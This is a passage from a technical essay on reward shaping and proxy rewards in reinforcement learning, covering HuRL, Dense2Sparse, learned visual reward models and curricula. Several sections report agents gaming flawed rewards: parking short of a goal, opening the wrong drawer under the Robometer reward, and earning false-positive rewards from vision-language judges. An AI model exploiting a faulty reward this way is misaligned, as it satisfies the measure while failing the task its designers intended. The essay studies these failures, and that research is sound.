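| 1 | 100 steps | ε | 0 |

If each reward lies between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100 at this discount factor, so the published bound at λ = 0 is useful only when ε is below 0.01.

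The tighter bound falls steadily as λ rises, while the look-ahead grows slowly at first and then steeply. That favours an intermediate λ. To extend the invented example, let the ceiling be 1 − 0.1(1 − λ) and let A be 2 + 18λ², so that λ = 0 gives the dense curve and λ = 1 the sparse one. The best λ is then √n/360 until n reaches 129,600 episodes, and 1 from there on. At n = 32,400, where both original curves give 88.9%, the best setting is λ = 0.5, which gives 91.4%. HuRL can also raise λ during training, which makes it a gradual handover.

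### Which errors in the guess do harm

Cheng and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to the heuristic's guess for every state changes neither the regret nor the bias, because it raises every policy's return by the same amount. This is narrower than their conclusion that only the heuristic's ordering of states matters, since the differences between guesses still matter even when the order is right.

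For example, an agent at λ = 0 can take a reward of 1 now and move to a state worth 0, or take nothing and move to a state worth 2. With correct guesses and no discounting, it waits for the 2. If the guesses are 0 and 0.2, the states are still ranked correctly, but the agent takes the 1. A correct ranking is closer to being enough when the task reward is sparse, because there is usually no immediate reward to weigh against the guess. If actions also have no random effects, the agent moves to the neighbouring state with the highest guess.

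Guesses that are too high are more dangerous than guesses that are too low. In a version of the corridor where reaching cell 10 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, with no time limit and γ = 0.99, the true value of cell 9 is 1. If the guess for cell 9 is 2, an agent that stays there receives 1.98(1 − λ) at every step, and staying is worth more than finishing unless λ is above about 0.99. If the guess is 0.5, the agent finishes at any λ.

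A guess that is too low can also do harm, but mainly along the best route, where it can discourage the agent from taking the next step. A guess that is too high can do harm anywhere the agent can go. Cheng and colleagues capture this in a second bound on the bias, with one term for underestimates along the best policy's path and another for overestimates along the learner's own path. The second term can't add to the bias if the heuristic is "improvable", which means that in every state s,

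max over actions of {r + γE[h(s′)]} ≥ h(s).

In other words, the guess for a state is never higher than the best value found by looking one step ahead. The value function of any policy meets this condition, and so does a guess of zero everywhere if rewards are never negative. In the corridor, a guess of 2 for cell 9 fails because the best next step is worth only 1.98.

This is the opposite of the usual advice in planning, where search algorithms such as A* use optimistic heuristics so that they don't discard the best route. The exploration method of Gupta and colleagues, described earlier, also needs its guess of each value to be an upper bound, because it uses the guess to rule states out. HuRL adds the guess to the reward, so the agent can collect extra reward where the guess is too high.

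### The ten-state chain

In the ten-cell chain from the first section, the agent starts in cell 3, cells 1 and 10 end the task, and γ = 0.9. The rewards Cheng and colleagues list in their caption can't be complete. They are 0.1 for moving left from cell 2, −0.2 for moving right from cell 4, 0.1 for moving right from cell 5, and zero otherwise. With these rewards, always moving right would return −0.099 and always moving left 0.09, yet they call always moving right the best policy.

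A chain with simpler rewards shows why the random policy's values guided the agent better. The agent earns 0.1 for leaving at the left end and 1 for leaving at the right. From cell 3, the left exit is worth 0.09 and the right exit is worth 0.53, so the agent should go right.

| Heuristic | Guess for cell 2 | Guess for cell 3 | Guess for cell 4 | λ at which the agent goes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
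| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | above 0.70 |
| Value of always moving left | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.081 | above about 0.64 |
| Value of moving at random | 0.086 | 0.079 | 0.091 | any |
| True best values | 0.478 | 0.531 | 0.590 | any |

A random walk sometimes reaches the right exit, so its values rise from cell 3 toward that exit. The leftward policy's values fall all the way from left to right, and using them as a heuristic is hardly better than using none.

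### HuRL on simulated robots

Cheng and colleagues tested HuRL on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using a common algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC). One was a sparse reaching task, with a reward of −1 at every step until the gripper was within 1 cm of the goal. Its heuristic was the current reward minus 100 times the remaining distance. The other four tasks already had dense rewards. For their heuristics, the researchers saved 50 policies from an earlier training run, collected about 500,000 moves with them, and trained a neural network to predict the returns. On these four tasks, every agent except plain SAC also began by imitating the same recorded moves.

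They tuned SAC first, then λ, and ran each method with 30 new random seeds:

| Task | Look-ahead in the original problem | Initial look-ahead with HuRL | λ rises to 1 by the end? | Effect of HuRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reaching | 10 steps | 2 steps | no | reached the best performance much faster |
| Hopper | 1,000 steps | 20 steps | no | much faster |
| HalfCheetah | 100 steps | 50 steps | no | slightly faster |
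| Swimmer | 1,000 steps | 20 steps | yes | faster, but perhaps a worse final policy |
| Humanoid | 100 steps | 9 steps | yes | much faster |

The look-aheads follow from the tuned values of γ and λ. In three of the five tasks, the tuned λ stayed almost constant, so the agent never returned to the original problem. Within those budgets, removing the bias was apparently not worth the slower learning. But the tuning maximised the area under the learning curve, which depends on early progress as well as the final result, so a designer who cared only about the final policy might have chosen different values.

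Swimmer needs a different explanation, because its λ had returned to 1 by the end of training, so the altered reward no longer limited the best achievable performance. If the final policy really was worse, the agent had probably settled early on behaviour that the heuristic favoured and failed to learn anything better.

Lowering the discount factor while setting the heuristic to zero gave no improvement over the imitation-trained SAC agent, so the learned heuristic contributed useful information. On Hopper, performance dropped when λ was above 0.98, which suggests that the shorter horizon also contributed to the speed-up.

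Potential-based shaping with the same heuristics did worse than no shaping. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the change in the scale of rewards and values, to which SAC is very sensitive. They also point out that shaping alone doesn't let the algorithm benefit from a shorter horizon. The first explanation fits Müller and Kudenko's results from adding constants to a potential.

The experiments gave less support to the theoretical case for pessimistic guesses. Assigning unfamiliar states the lowest return in the data helped slightly on HalfCheetah and hurt on Humanoid and Swimmer, although it still beat plain SAC. The method doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so these results don't test the theorem directly.

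They also ran HuRL on 16 video games from the Procgen benchmark, with 20 runs per game and the same settings for all. HuRL improved on plain PPO in half of the games and roughly matched it in most of the others.

Only the reaching task compares a sparse reward with a dense guide, and its simulator supplied exact positions, so measurement error didn't affect the results. The learned heuristics came from data generated by already trained policies. The comparison doesn't count the work of producing that data, so HuRL's gains apply when such data already exists.

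### Cutting the horizon at a fixed step

An earlier method makes the same trade with a hard cutoff. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, shape the reward with an estimate V̂ of an expert's value function and then optimise only the next k steps. In terms of rewards, the agent maximises

(discounted rewards over k steps) + γᵏV̂(state after k steps) − V̂(current state).

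At k = 1 this gives the same choices as HuRL at λ = 0. With no cutoff, the agent solves the original task.

They use an example to prove that k = 1 can perform badly. The agent chooses between two tracks at every step, one free and the other costing 1 per step. The true future cost is 0 from the free track and 1 from the other, since the agent can always switch back. The estimate is slightly above 0.5 for the free track and slightly below 0.5 for the costly one, so the agent chooses the costly track every time and incurs a total cost of γ/(1 − γ). The tighter HuRL bound at λ = 0 is 2γε/(1 − γ). The difference between this bound and the agent's total cost shrinks to zero as the estimates approach 0.5, so no better general bound is possible at λ = 0.

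With a longer window, the loss is at most a constant times

γᵏε / (1 − γᵏ).

For γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying ε falls from 99 at k = 1 to 9.5 at k = 10 and 1.5 at k = 50. The theorem assumes that a single policy minimises the k-step cost from every state. Such a policy may not exist, because the best action can depend on how many steps remain in the window.

Sun and colleagues tested the method with 25 random seeds per task. They trained an expert with TRPO, a standard algorithm, then learned V̂ from recordings of that expert. On Acrobot, where a two-link arm must swing up, they cut the episode to 200 steps to make chance successes rarer. Agents with windows of 50 and 100 steps then did much better than TRPO without shaping. On four tasks with continuous movements, agents with k = 1 learned very little, and good performance required a window of about 20–30% of the full horizon.

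That is a far larger share than HuRL's 20 steps out of 1,000 on Hopper. The difference may come from the data used to make the guesses. An expert's recordings cover only the states an expert visits, while HuRL's 50 policies ranged from beginner to skilled. The two papers also used different algorithms, so comparing them can't show whether the data caused the difference.

The results for full-horizon shaping also differ. Sun and colleagues found that shaping without a cutoff beat TRPO without shaping on the continuous tasks, but in the HuRL experiments it made SAC worse.

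### Later versions of the trade

Lowering the discount factor is the easiest way to shorten a horizon, but it works badly with a sparse reward. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away is worth less than 0.00003 now. For this reason, *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) rules out the approach for long goal-reaching tasks. The heuristic is needed to replace the future rewards that a shorter horizon removes.

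*Improving Offline RL by Blending Heuristics* (Geng, Pacchiano et al., 2023) adapts HuRL to agents that learn only from recorded attempts. Its heuristic is the return that followed each state in the recording. The method gives the heuristic more weight in attempts that went well, where it should be closer to the best achievable value, and less in attempts that went badly. Adding this to four existing algorithms raised their performance by 9% on average over 27 datasets. An offline agent can't discover its mistakes by trying things out, so varying the weight between attempts is a sensible way to limit the bias.

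Another option is to improve the heuristic itself. For shortest-path problems, *Beyond Single-Step Updates* (Hadar, Agostinelli and Shperberg, 2025) searches a limited number of steps ahead, then updates each state's heuristic to the lowest sum of the real costs up to the edge of the search and the heuristic value there. Truncated horizon search uses the same sum to choose actions, but here it trains the heuristic, so ε can shrink as learning continues.

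*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) argues that methods which preserve the best policy often fail when training data is limited, because their guarantee applies to a policy the agent may never reach. Its method, HEPO, instead trains on the task reward and the heuristic reward together, under the constraint that the policy must do better at the task than one trained on the heuristic reward alone. In the illustration at the start of this section, a policy that met this constraint would stay above the dense curve at every budget.

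In the paper's experiments, HEPO outperformed PPO with the expert-written rewards of a standard robotics benchmark. With rewards written by non-experts, PPO often failed, while HEPO could match the performance reached with expert rewards. However, the constraint sets only a minimum, so a policy can beat a poor heuristic policy without doing the task well.

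## Comparing a proxy with an oracle reward

Most of the robot experiments described so far took their progress measurements straight from a simulator, so they show little about how much a faulty measurement reduces performance. The direct way to measure this is to train the same agent twice, once on the proxy and once on the oracle reward, which applies the same formula to the true state. In the corridor, a perfect learner always succeeds with the oracle reward and never succeeds with the proxy, so the miscalibrated camera lowers the success rate by 100 percentage points. With a real learner, the difference is harder to interpret.

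### What each comparison isolates

A full experiment has four arms: the sparse reward, the dense proxy, the oracle reward, and a staged reward that starts with the proxy and ends with the sparse reward.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Oracle and dense proxy | The cost of errors in measuring the state |
| Oracle and sparse | The benefit of frequent feedback, minus any harm from a formula that doesn't match the task |
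| Staged and dense proxy | The benefit of withdrawing the proxy |
| Staged and oracle | How close a robot without an oracle reward can get to one that has it |

These interpretations require everything else to be equal, including the starting policy, the algorithm and its settings, the amount of training, and the information the policy receives. That last condition is easy to get wrong because a robot often uses the same camera to decide how to move and to compute its reward. If the oracle condition replaces the camera with exact positions for both purposes, its agent gets better observations as well as a better reward.

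Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time when both its observations and its reward come from the camera, 90% when only the reward is exact, and 100% when both are exact. Correcting the reward accounts for only 20 of the 30 points between the first and last results.

Errors in what a policy observes can do a lot of harm by themselves. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a policy in simulation to pick up a box and carry it to a target, then ran it on a physical robot that located the box with a camera. The policy succeeded in two of five attempts, and in all five after they retrained it with random errors of about 1 cm in the positions it observed. The robot wasn't learning during these attempts, so errors in a reward can't explain the three failures.

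A comparison can also change the environment by accident. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), robot policies train inside a learned model that generates video of each action's outcome. The baseline trains in an ordinary simulator with the simulator's own reward. The two environments respond differently to actions, so the paper warns against treating the comparison as a test of the reward alone. Researchers can't directly apply the exact reward to the generated video, because the simulator's success test needs spatial information that the video doesn't provide.

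All arms of the comparison need the same performance measure. It also helps to check whether the learning curves have levelled off, because part of the performance gap may come from incomplete learning.

### The Dense2Sparse experiment

*Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, the 2020 paper that introduced the Dense2Sparse handover, reports an early experiment with all four experimental arms. The researchers trained a simulated seven-joint robot arm using TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous movements. Episodes lasted 200 steps, and the discount factor was 0.9.

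A neural network estimated the position of a 5 cm block from images taken by a single fixed camera. After training on 80,000 images, the network had an average error of 1.4 cm. The policy took these estimates as input, and the dense reward used them to measure progress.

In the reaching task, the gripper had to touch the block or come within 3 cm of its centre. The sparse reward was 1 at each step where it did so and 0 otherwise. The dense reward was 1 − tanh(10d), where d is the distance in metres, and jumped to 1 within 3 cm. It was about 0.24 at 10 cm and 0.71 just outside the 3 cm zone.

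In the lifting task, the arm had to grasp the block and raise it 4 cm. The dense reward used the distance formula until the arm grasped the block, then gave 1 per step for holding it and 2.25 for lifting it. The "sparse" reward gave 1 for touching the block, 1.25 for grasping it and 2.25 for lifting it, so it included some partial credit.

The researchers scored every arm with the dense formula, computed from true positions, and also measured success over 1,000 test episodes. Each result is an average of three training runs, and the returns are approximate.

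| Training reward | Reaching: return | Reaching: success | Lifting: return | Lifting: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 120 | 95% | 260 | 60% |
| Dense proxy | 165 | 100% | 260 | 65% |
| Dense2Sparse | 175 | 100% | 350 | 99% |
| Oracle | slightly above 175 | 100% | 350 | 99% |

In the reaching task, agents learned at a similar speed with the dense proxy and with Dense2Sparse, and much more slowly with the sparse reward. In the lifting task, agents trained on either reward alone stalled at about 260, while the Dense2Sparse agent nearly matched the one trained on the oracle reward.

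The researchers then shifted the camera by 5° and by 10° and repeated the reaching task. They kept the same position network, so its estimates became much worse.

| Camera shift | Return with sparse reward | Return with dense proxy | Return with Dense2Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 165 | 175 |
| 5° | 80 | 155 | 175 |
| 10° | 55 | 105 | 175 |

Dense2Sparse still succeeded in every test episode. The success rate with the sparse reward fell from 95% to 50% and then to 33%.

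### Did accumulated error lower the limit?

The researchers blame accumulated error for the lower performance limit of a policy trained on the dense reward. They offered this as an intuition and didn't measure how much error accumulated or whether it favoured worse policies.

The best evidence for their claim is the comparison of Dense2Sparse with the dense proxy as the camera gets worse. Both agents had the same camera view and started on the same reward, but the gap between their returns grew from about 10 to 20, and then to 70. Dense2Sparse kept its return of 175, so a good policy was possible even with the worst view, but the agent that stayed on the proxy didn't find it.

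This is good evidence that staying on a bad proxy is harmful, but the two agents finished on rewards with different formulas as well as different errors. A cleaner test would give an agent the shifted camera's view and a dense reward computed from exact positions. The paper's oracle may not have been set up this way, because one passage describes exact positions as an input to the reward, while others describe the oracle as having accurate state information too.

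The researchers treat the sparse reward as accurate whatever the camera does, so the agent trained on it must have done worse mainly because of what its policy saw. A policy that always succeeds was still reachable, because Dense2Sparse finished on the same reward with the same view and always succeeded. The worse view must therefore have made learning harder. It probably did the same to the agent trained on the dense proxy, so some of that agent's fall from 165 to 105 may also come from incomplete learning.

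The lifting result raises a similar doubt. The 65% success rate with the dense proxy is an average over three runs that varied widely. All three used the same reward and so had the same best possible performance, which means the variation came from learning. Some runs may have learned to lift while others got stuck.

The reward formula suggests one way the agent could get stuck. Holding the gripper 1 cm from the block's centre earns 0.90 per step, and grasping the block earns 1. A camera error of 1.4 cm can change the reward by more than this 0.10 difference, so the agent may struggle to learn that grasping is better. With the sparse reward, moving from a touch to a grasp adds a clear 0.25.

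The discount factor also makes it unlikely that errors mattered by adding up over the whole episode. At γ = 0.9, a reward 30 steps ahead counts for only 4% of the same reward now. Only the test return counts all 200 steps without discounting.

In the reaching task, the proxy's error had little effect on the final policy when the camera was in its original position. A gap of 10 over 200 steps is 0.05 per step. An agent would lose 10 by spending about 34 steps just outside the 3 cm zone instead of inside it. This loss doesn't affect the success rate, because a gripper that aims 1.4 cm off centre still touches the block. The corridor task had no such tolerance, so an error of one cell made the agent fail every time. If the reaching task had required an accuracy of 1 cm, the same camera would probably have limited the success rate too.

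### Corrupting only the reward

A researcher can avoid the shared-camera problem by giving the policy accurate observations and adding errors only to the reward. Such tests were still uncommon in 2018, when *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* noted that research on robust agents had mainly dealt with noisy observations.

*MDP Playground* (2019), a set of small artificial tasks whose difficulties researchers can adjust separately, includes a setting for random noise in the reward. Performance declined gradually as the noise increased, and agents still made progress when its standard deviation was 1, the same scale as the rewards. This fits the earlier analysis of zero-mean noise.

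Errors that consistently favour one outcome are more dangerous. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied agents that receive a reward of 1 at the goal and extra rewards for following written instructions along the way. Normally, a vision-language model decides whether the agent has followed an instruction. The researchers replaced it with an oracle and added either false positives, which reward the wrong behaviour, or false negatives, which withhold a deserved reward. False positives reduced the final score more than false negatives did.

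Their explanation draws on the HuRL analysis in the previous section, where guesses that are too high can attract an agent to bad states. Also, an agent that misses a reward along the way because of a false negative can still receive the full reward at the goal. False negatives would probably do more harm if the extra rewards were the agent's only feedback.

They also found that false positives were common in practice. The models gave high scores to recordings played backwards and to instructions with "do not" added. An agent could therefore collect rewards for behaviour that did not follow the instruction.

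#### How accurate a learned reward has to be

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested learned rewards on three simulated manipulation tasks. They trained vision-language models to watch a whole attempt and predict success or failure, a continuous progress score, or a progress score from 1 to 5, and used the prediction as the reward at the end of the attempt. Both kinds of progress score worked nearly as well as the simulator's true success signal, while predicted success or failure worked much worse. One likely reason is that a small error in a progress score changes the reward only slightly, whereas a wrong success label changes it from one extreme to the other.

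Lee and colleagues also compared versions of the 1-to-5 model with different average errors. More accurate versions led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Razin and colleagues found that more accurate reward models can be less effective for training, but the two studies measured accuracy differently. Razin and colleagues considered only the order of the scores, while Lee and colleagues measured the distance from the correct score. A model that ranked every attempt correctly but gave them all nearly the same score would do badly on the second measure.

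They then trained a physical robot with a person as the oracle:

| Reward | Moving a toy onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person judging success | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B, the researchers' model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, from Google DeepMind | 10% | 45% |

Each success rate comes from 20 attempts. The person's advantage over RoboReward 8B is 15 successes to 10 on one task and 18 to 16 on the other, which could easily be chance. The gap between the person and the Google model is too large to be chance. The person's reward also differed in form from RoboReward 8B's, since the person gave only 0 or 1 and the model gave a progress score.

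#### An error that the success rate hides

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in *CriticHack*, using the same starting policy, algorithm and training budget for each reward. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They evaluated each trained policy on 512 starting situations, recording how often it succeeded and how often it failed while opening the upper drawer further.

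| Training reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's measure of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, a learned visual reward | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with the other drawers put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training with Robometer produced a success rate 3.7 points lower than training with the simulator's reward, a difference that could be close to zero. Training would have appeared to go well to someone tracking only the success rate, but Robometer also produced a wrong-drawer rate about nine points higher, with a margin of error of about four points.

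Robometer had also looked accurate beforehand. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But in most failures the robot achieved little, and these were easy to recognise. When the failure was an opened upper drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Suppose training maximises the reward r minus a penalty β for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The best policy then produces each attempt τ with a probability proportional to

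π₀(τ) × e^(r(τ)/β).

When the penalty is large, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. At 1/β = 1, successes would become roughly e^0.32 ≈ 1.38 times as common and wrong-drawer failures e^0.29 ≈ 1.34 times as common. Both would grow at the expense of attempts that achieve little.

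This calculation needs only attempts by the starting policy, so the researchers could make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube while ignoring a decoy. They predicted that Robometer would encourage stacking the decoy in one of three arrangements. In that arrangement, the share of decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69%, and in the other two it fell to zero. Similar predictions held in all nine of their studies, although they made two of the predictions after training.

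The last row of the drawer table comes closest to isolating a single proxy error. After each attempt, the researchers moved every drawer not named in the instruction back to its original position, rendered the images again and gave them to Robometer. The reward model was unchanged, but opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Rendering the images again without moving the drawers back didn't help, so the improvement must have come from moving them back.

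The same pattern appeared on a physical robot, with 120 attempts for each reward. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% with Robometer, but only to 10.0% with the simulator's reward and 10.8% with the corrected Robometer. All of the training was in simulation, so training on a real robot would need some other way to correct the reward.

### When an exact reward is still a poor one

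An oracle reward removes measurement errors, but an agent can still learn poorly from it. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a simulated arm to push a box, slide a puck and carry a box to a target. They compared a pass-or-fail reward with several rewards based on the exact distance between the object and the target, including the negative squared distance. They tested each type of reward with and without hindsight experience replay, which also treats each attempt as practice for reaching the position where the object ended up.

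With the pass-or-fail reward, the agents with hindsight replay solved all three tasks almost perfectly, and those without it solved none. With the distance rewards, neither kind of agent solved any task. Rescaling the distances, clipping large ones and rewarding the gripper for approaching the object didn't help.

The researchers suggest two reasons. The distance reward differs from the success condition, which requires only that the object end up close enough to the target. The distance reward also penalises clumsy pushes, and some agents learned not to touch the box at all.

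The squared distance illustrates the second reason. Suppose a box is 10 cm from the target, and an unskilled push is equally likely to move it 5 cm closer or 5 cm further away. The penalty is 100 if the agent leaves the box alone, and either 25 or 225 if it pushes, which averages 125. An agent that can't yet control its pushes therefore does better by leaving the box alone. With the pass-or-fail reward, a bad push doesn't lower the reward if the box was already outside the target zone.

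This explanation suggests that the agent didn't learn well enough from the distance reward, since an agent that learned perfectly from it would normally bring the object to the target and succeed. The result also doesn't show that distance rewards fail in general. A reviewer for NeurIPS, where the paper appeared, suggested also testing hindsight replay with shaping on a task where shaping alone was known to work.

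How well an agent learns from a reward formula also depends on the algorithm. Booth and colleagues used a small grid world in which an agent has to eat as often as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The true measure of success is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function in this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and the simulator tracks the true combination at every step.

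They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the task. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. Random variation between runs explains some of this, because each score was an average of only ten runs. But the differences in the most extreme cases remained when the researchers repeated them up to 1,000 times.

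They also compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions written by experts. One function led to a total score of 232,055 with DDQN, a variant of DQN, but a score of only 107 with A2C, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 functions was the sparse task reward.

The experts in the study had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Of the 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some layouts of the grid. Under one of these rewards, the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. Of the 22 participants who tried more than one reward and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one standard algorithm. Almost all participants (97%) added shaping, although the available algorithms could learn from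 the sparse reward.

If researchers tune the reward formula and the algorithm on exact positions and then switch to camera estimates, the settings will have been chosen only for the oracle arm. Tuning each arm separately, or repeating the comparison with a second algorithm, would show how much of the gap between the arms depends on those choices.

An agent trained on a learned reward can even score higher on the oracle reward than an agent trained on the oracle reward itself. Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*, tested SORS, the method described earlier that learns a dense reward by ranking whole attempts. They used six simulated walking and swimming tasks that have a dense reward. The SORS agent received only the sum of that reward every 20 steps and had to learn its own dense reward from these sums, while another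 agent trained on the original dense reward.

On four tasks, the agent trained with SORS and the agent trained with the original reward learned at a similar speed and reached about the same final performance. The original reward was better on HalfCheetah, and SORS was better on Swimmer. Each result is an average of five runs, and the researchers judged both agents by the original reward.

In the Swimmer result, the agent trained on the original reward lost only because it hadn't learned well enough. The policy that maximizes that reward also scores best on the evaluation measure, so the reward itself didn't limit how well the agent could do. A proxy that is easier to learn from can therefore match or beat an oracle, even if the best policy for the proxy is worse than the best policy for the oracle.

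## Starting with the dense proxy and finishing on the sparse reward

An agent can train on the dense proxy first and then switch to the sparse reward. After the switch, the proxy's errors no longer limit the best policy the agent could reach, because the agent is now optimizing the sparse reward. Those errors affect only the policy the agent starts the second stage with and how long it then takes to learn.

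### One step short of the goal

In the corridor, an agent trained on the proxy alone walks to cell 9 and stays there, so it never succeeds. If training then switches to the sparse reward and the agent still picks a random action one time in ten, it will happen to step right at the end of about 3.3% of episodes, finishing in cell 10 and earning a reward of 1.

That is less than the 5% for an agent that moves at random, because the parked agent tends to return to cell 9. But the parked agent's successes usually differ from its failures only in the last move, so credit assignment is much easier. In a corridor of 101 cells with 500 steps, the proxy would also make successes far more common. A random agent would finish in the last cell in fewer than one episode in a million, while an agent parked one cell short would still do so in about 3.3% of episodes.

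The size of the proxy's error still matters. If the camera placed the goal at cell 7, the agent would have to move three cells against its learned policy by chance, which happens in about one episode in 24,000. Switching to the sparse reward removes the proxy's limit on final performance in both cases, but with 10,000 episodes left, the agent trained with the goal at cell 7 would probably never reach the real goal.

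### What has to be in place at the switch

The agent has to succeed occasionally by the time the proxy is removed, or it gets no feedback. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *RHYVE* with a simulated arm that stacks cubes. They compared training on the final reward from the start with training on an easier dense reward first, for 50 or 100 epochs (rounds of training). On a scale from 0 to 1, the peak success score was 0 without the dense reward, 0.0001 after 50 epochs of it and 0.0028 after 100. The comparison can't rank the schedules because each had only three runs and there were almost no successes.

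The agent also has to keep exploring. If the parked agent in the corridor acts at random 1% of the time instead of 10%, it succeeds in only about 0.3% of episodes, and with no randomness it never succeeds. Many algorithms explore less as the policy settles, so after a long first stage the agent may explore too little to find the sparse reward in the second.

Finally, the completion signal has to be correct. If it also comes from the miscalibrated camera, stopping on cell 9 counts as success and the handover changes nothing. The Robo-Dopamine robots had a similar weakness because one model supplied both their progress estimates and their success reward.

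Even when all of this holds, the agent can get stuck in the behaviour it learned in the first stage. Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, studied curricula, which start an agent on easier versions of a task. Their agent had to intercept a target and received an informative reward only within a set distance of it. Curricula barely helped when that distance was large enough to make rewards frequent, but when rewards were rare, the agent sometimes couldn't learn without a curriculum. This was especially true when the agent also had to save effort, because saving effort and reaching the target could favour different behaviours.

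The useful curricula made rewards less sparse and steered the agent away from bad local optima, which are poor policies that no small change improves. A faulty proxy can steer the agent into one, as may have happened to HuRL's Swimmer agent.

### When to withdraw the proxy

The simplest method is to switch from the dense proxy to the sparse reward at a step chosen in advance, as in Dense2Sparse, so the designer has to guess how long the agent will take to become competent.

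A gradual handover lowers the proxy's weight over many steps. In an early example, *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), simulated bodies, including humanoids, learned to compete against each other. A dense "exploration reward" helped them learn basic movements and faded to zero, typically after 10–15% of training. For the rest of training, they received only the sparse reward for the contest. HuRL's rising λ and the travel-planning curriculum that Wu and colleagues used for language models are also gradual handovers.

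Behaviour can change abruptly even when the weight changes gradually. In the corridor, an agent without a clock does best by standing in cell 10 only if the proxy's weight is below about 0.24. If the weight falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 10,000 episodes, staying in cell 9 is the best policy for about the first 7,600, and then standing in cell 10 becomes best. A schedule that stopped at 0.3 would never remove the ceiling, because staying in cell 9 would still be the best policy.

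Potential-based shaping has no such ceiling, but a changing weight can introduce one. Suppose the agent enters a state with potential 0.5 while the weight is 1, and leaves it when the weight is 0.8. Without discounting, shaping adds 0.5 to its reward on arrival and subtracts only 0.4 on departure. Bahrpeyma points out that the weight has to be part of the potential. Devlin and Kudenko's rule for changing potentials then applies, and the terms cancel again. If the weight changes only between attempts, the problem doesn't arise, because a fixed multiple of a potential is also a potential.

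Training can switch when the agent appears ready, rather than on a schedule. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, tried three triggers on simulated robots. Two fired when the reward or the policy's training loss crossed a threshold. The third fired when the reward levelled off, meaning that a line fitted to recent rewards had a slope close to zero. It also required a reward at least 1.5 times that of a random policy, because the curve is also flat before an agent starts learning. On a task with a swimming fish, neither threshold trigger ever fired. The researchers adopted the levelling-off trigger because it needs no threshold tuned to the task.

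RHyVE uses a more direct test. It copies the agent at a checkpoint, trains each copy briefly on a different reward, and compares the copies on a common measure of success. On the main task, in which a simulated arm opens a cabinet, this test first became reliable at checkpoint 1,000, long after the best fixed time to switch rewards, which was epoch 50.

Three automatic selectors also did badly on that task, with peak success scores of 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.39 for the fixed switch. The most cautious selector never switched in half of its runs. The researchers chose the fixed switch using three development runs. On the other five runs, it averaged 0.394, compared with 0.259 for agents that trained on the final reward from the start. Choosing the switch from a few trial runs therefore worked better than choosing it automatically, though five runs are a small test.

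### Learning how much to trust the proxy

A designer can also let the learner set the weight. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, train on

r(s, a) + z(s, a) × f(s, a),

where r is the true reward, f the shaping reward and z a learned weight that can differ between states and actions. The policy maximises this sum, while the weights change in whatever direction makes the resulting policy earn more true reward.

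The difficulty is working out how a change in the weights will change the policy. One version of the method gives the policy the weights as an input, which lets it calculate the effect directly. A second traces the effect through the latest policy update. If giving more weight to a shaping reward would have moved the policy towards actions with higher true returns, the method raises that weight. The third also tracks effects from earlier updates.

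The researchers tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps. The true reward was −1 if the pole fell and 0 otherwise. When a shaping reward gave 0.1 for pushing in the helpful direction, two versions raised their average weights on it from 1 to about 1.5 and 1.8. When the shaping reward instead penalised helpful pushes by 0.1, the weights turned negative, which converted the penalty into a reward. Agents that added this harmful reward without weighting it did poorly throughout, while the two versions that trace the policy updates came close to the roughly 180 steps that PPO reached without shaping. Each result is an average of 20 runs.

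A single learned weight did better than the full method when the shaping reward was entirely helpful or entirely harmful, but worse when it was helpful for a pole leaning right and harmful for one leaning left. In a harder test on simulated robots, the shaping reward favoured weak joint forces, which conflicted with moving well. On the Hopper robot, both versions first reduced the forces and then increased them again, and far outperformed agents with a fixed weight.

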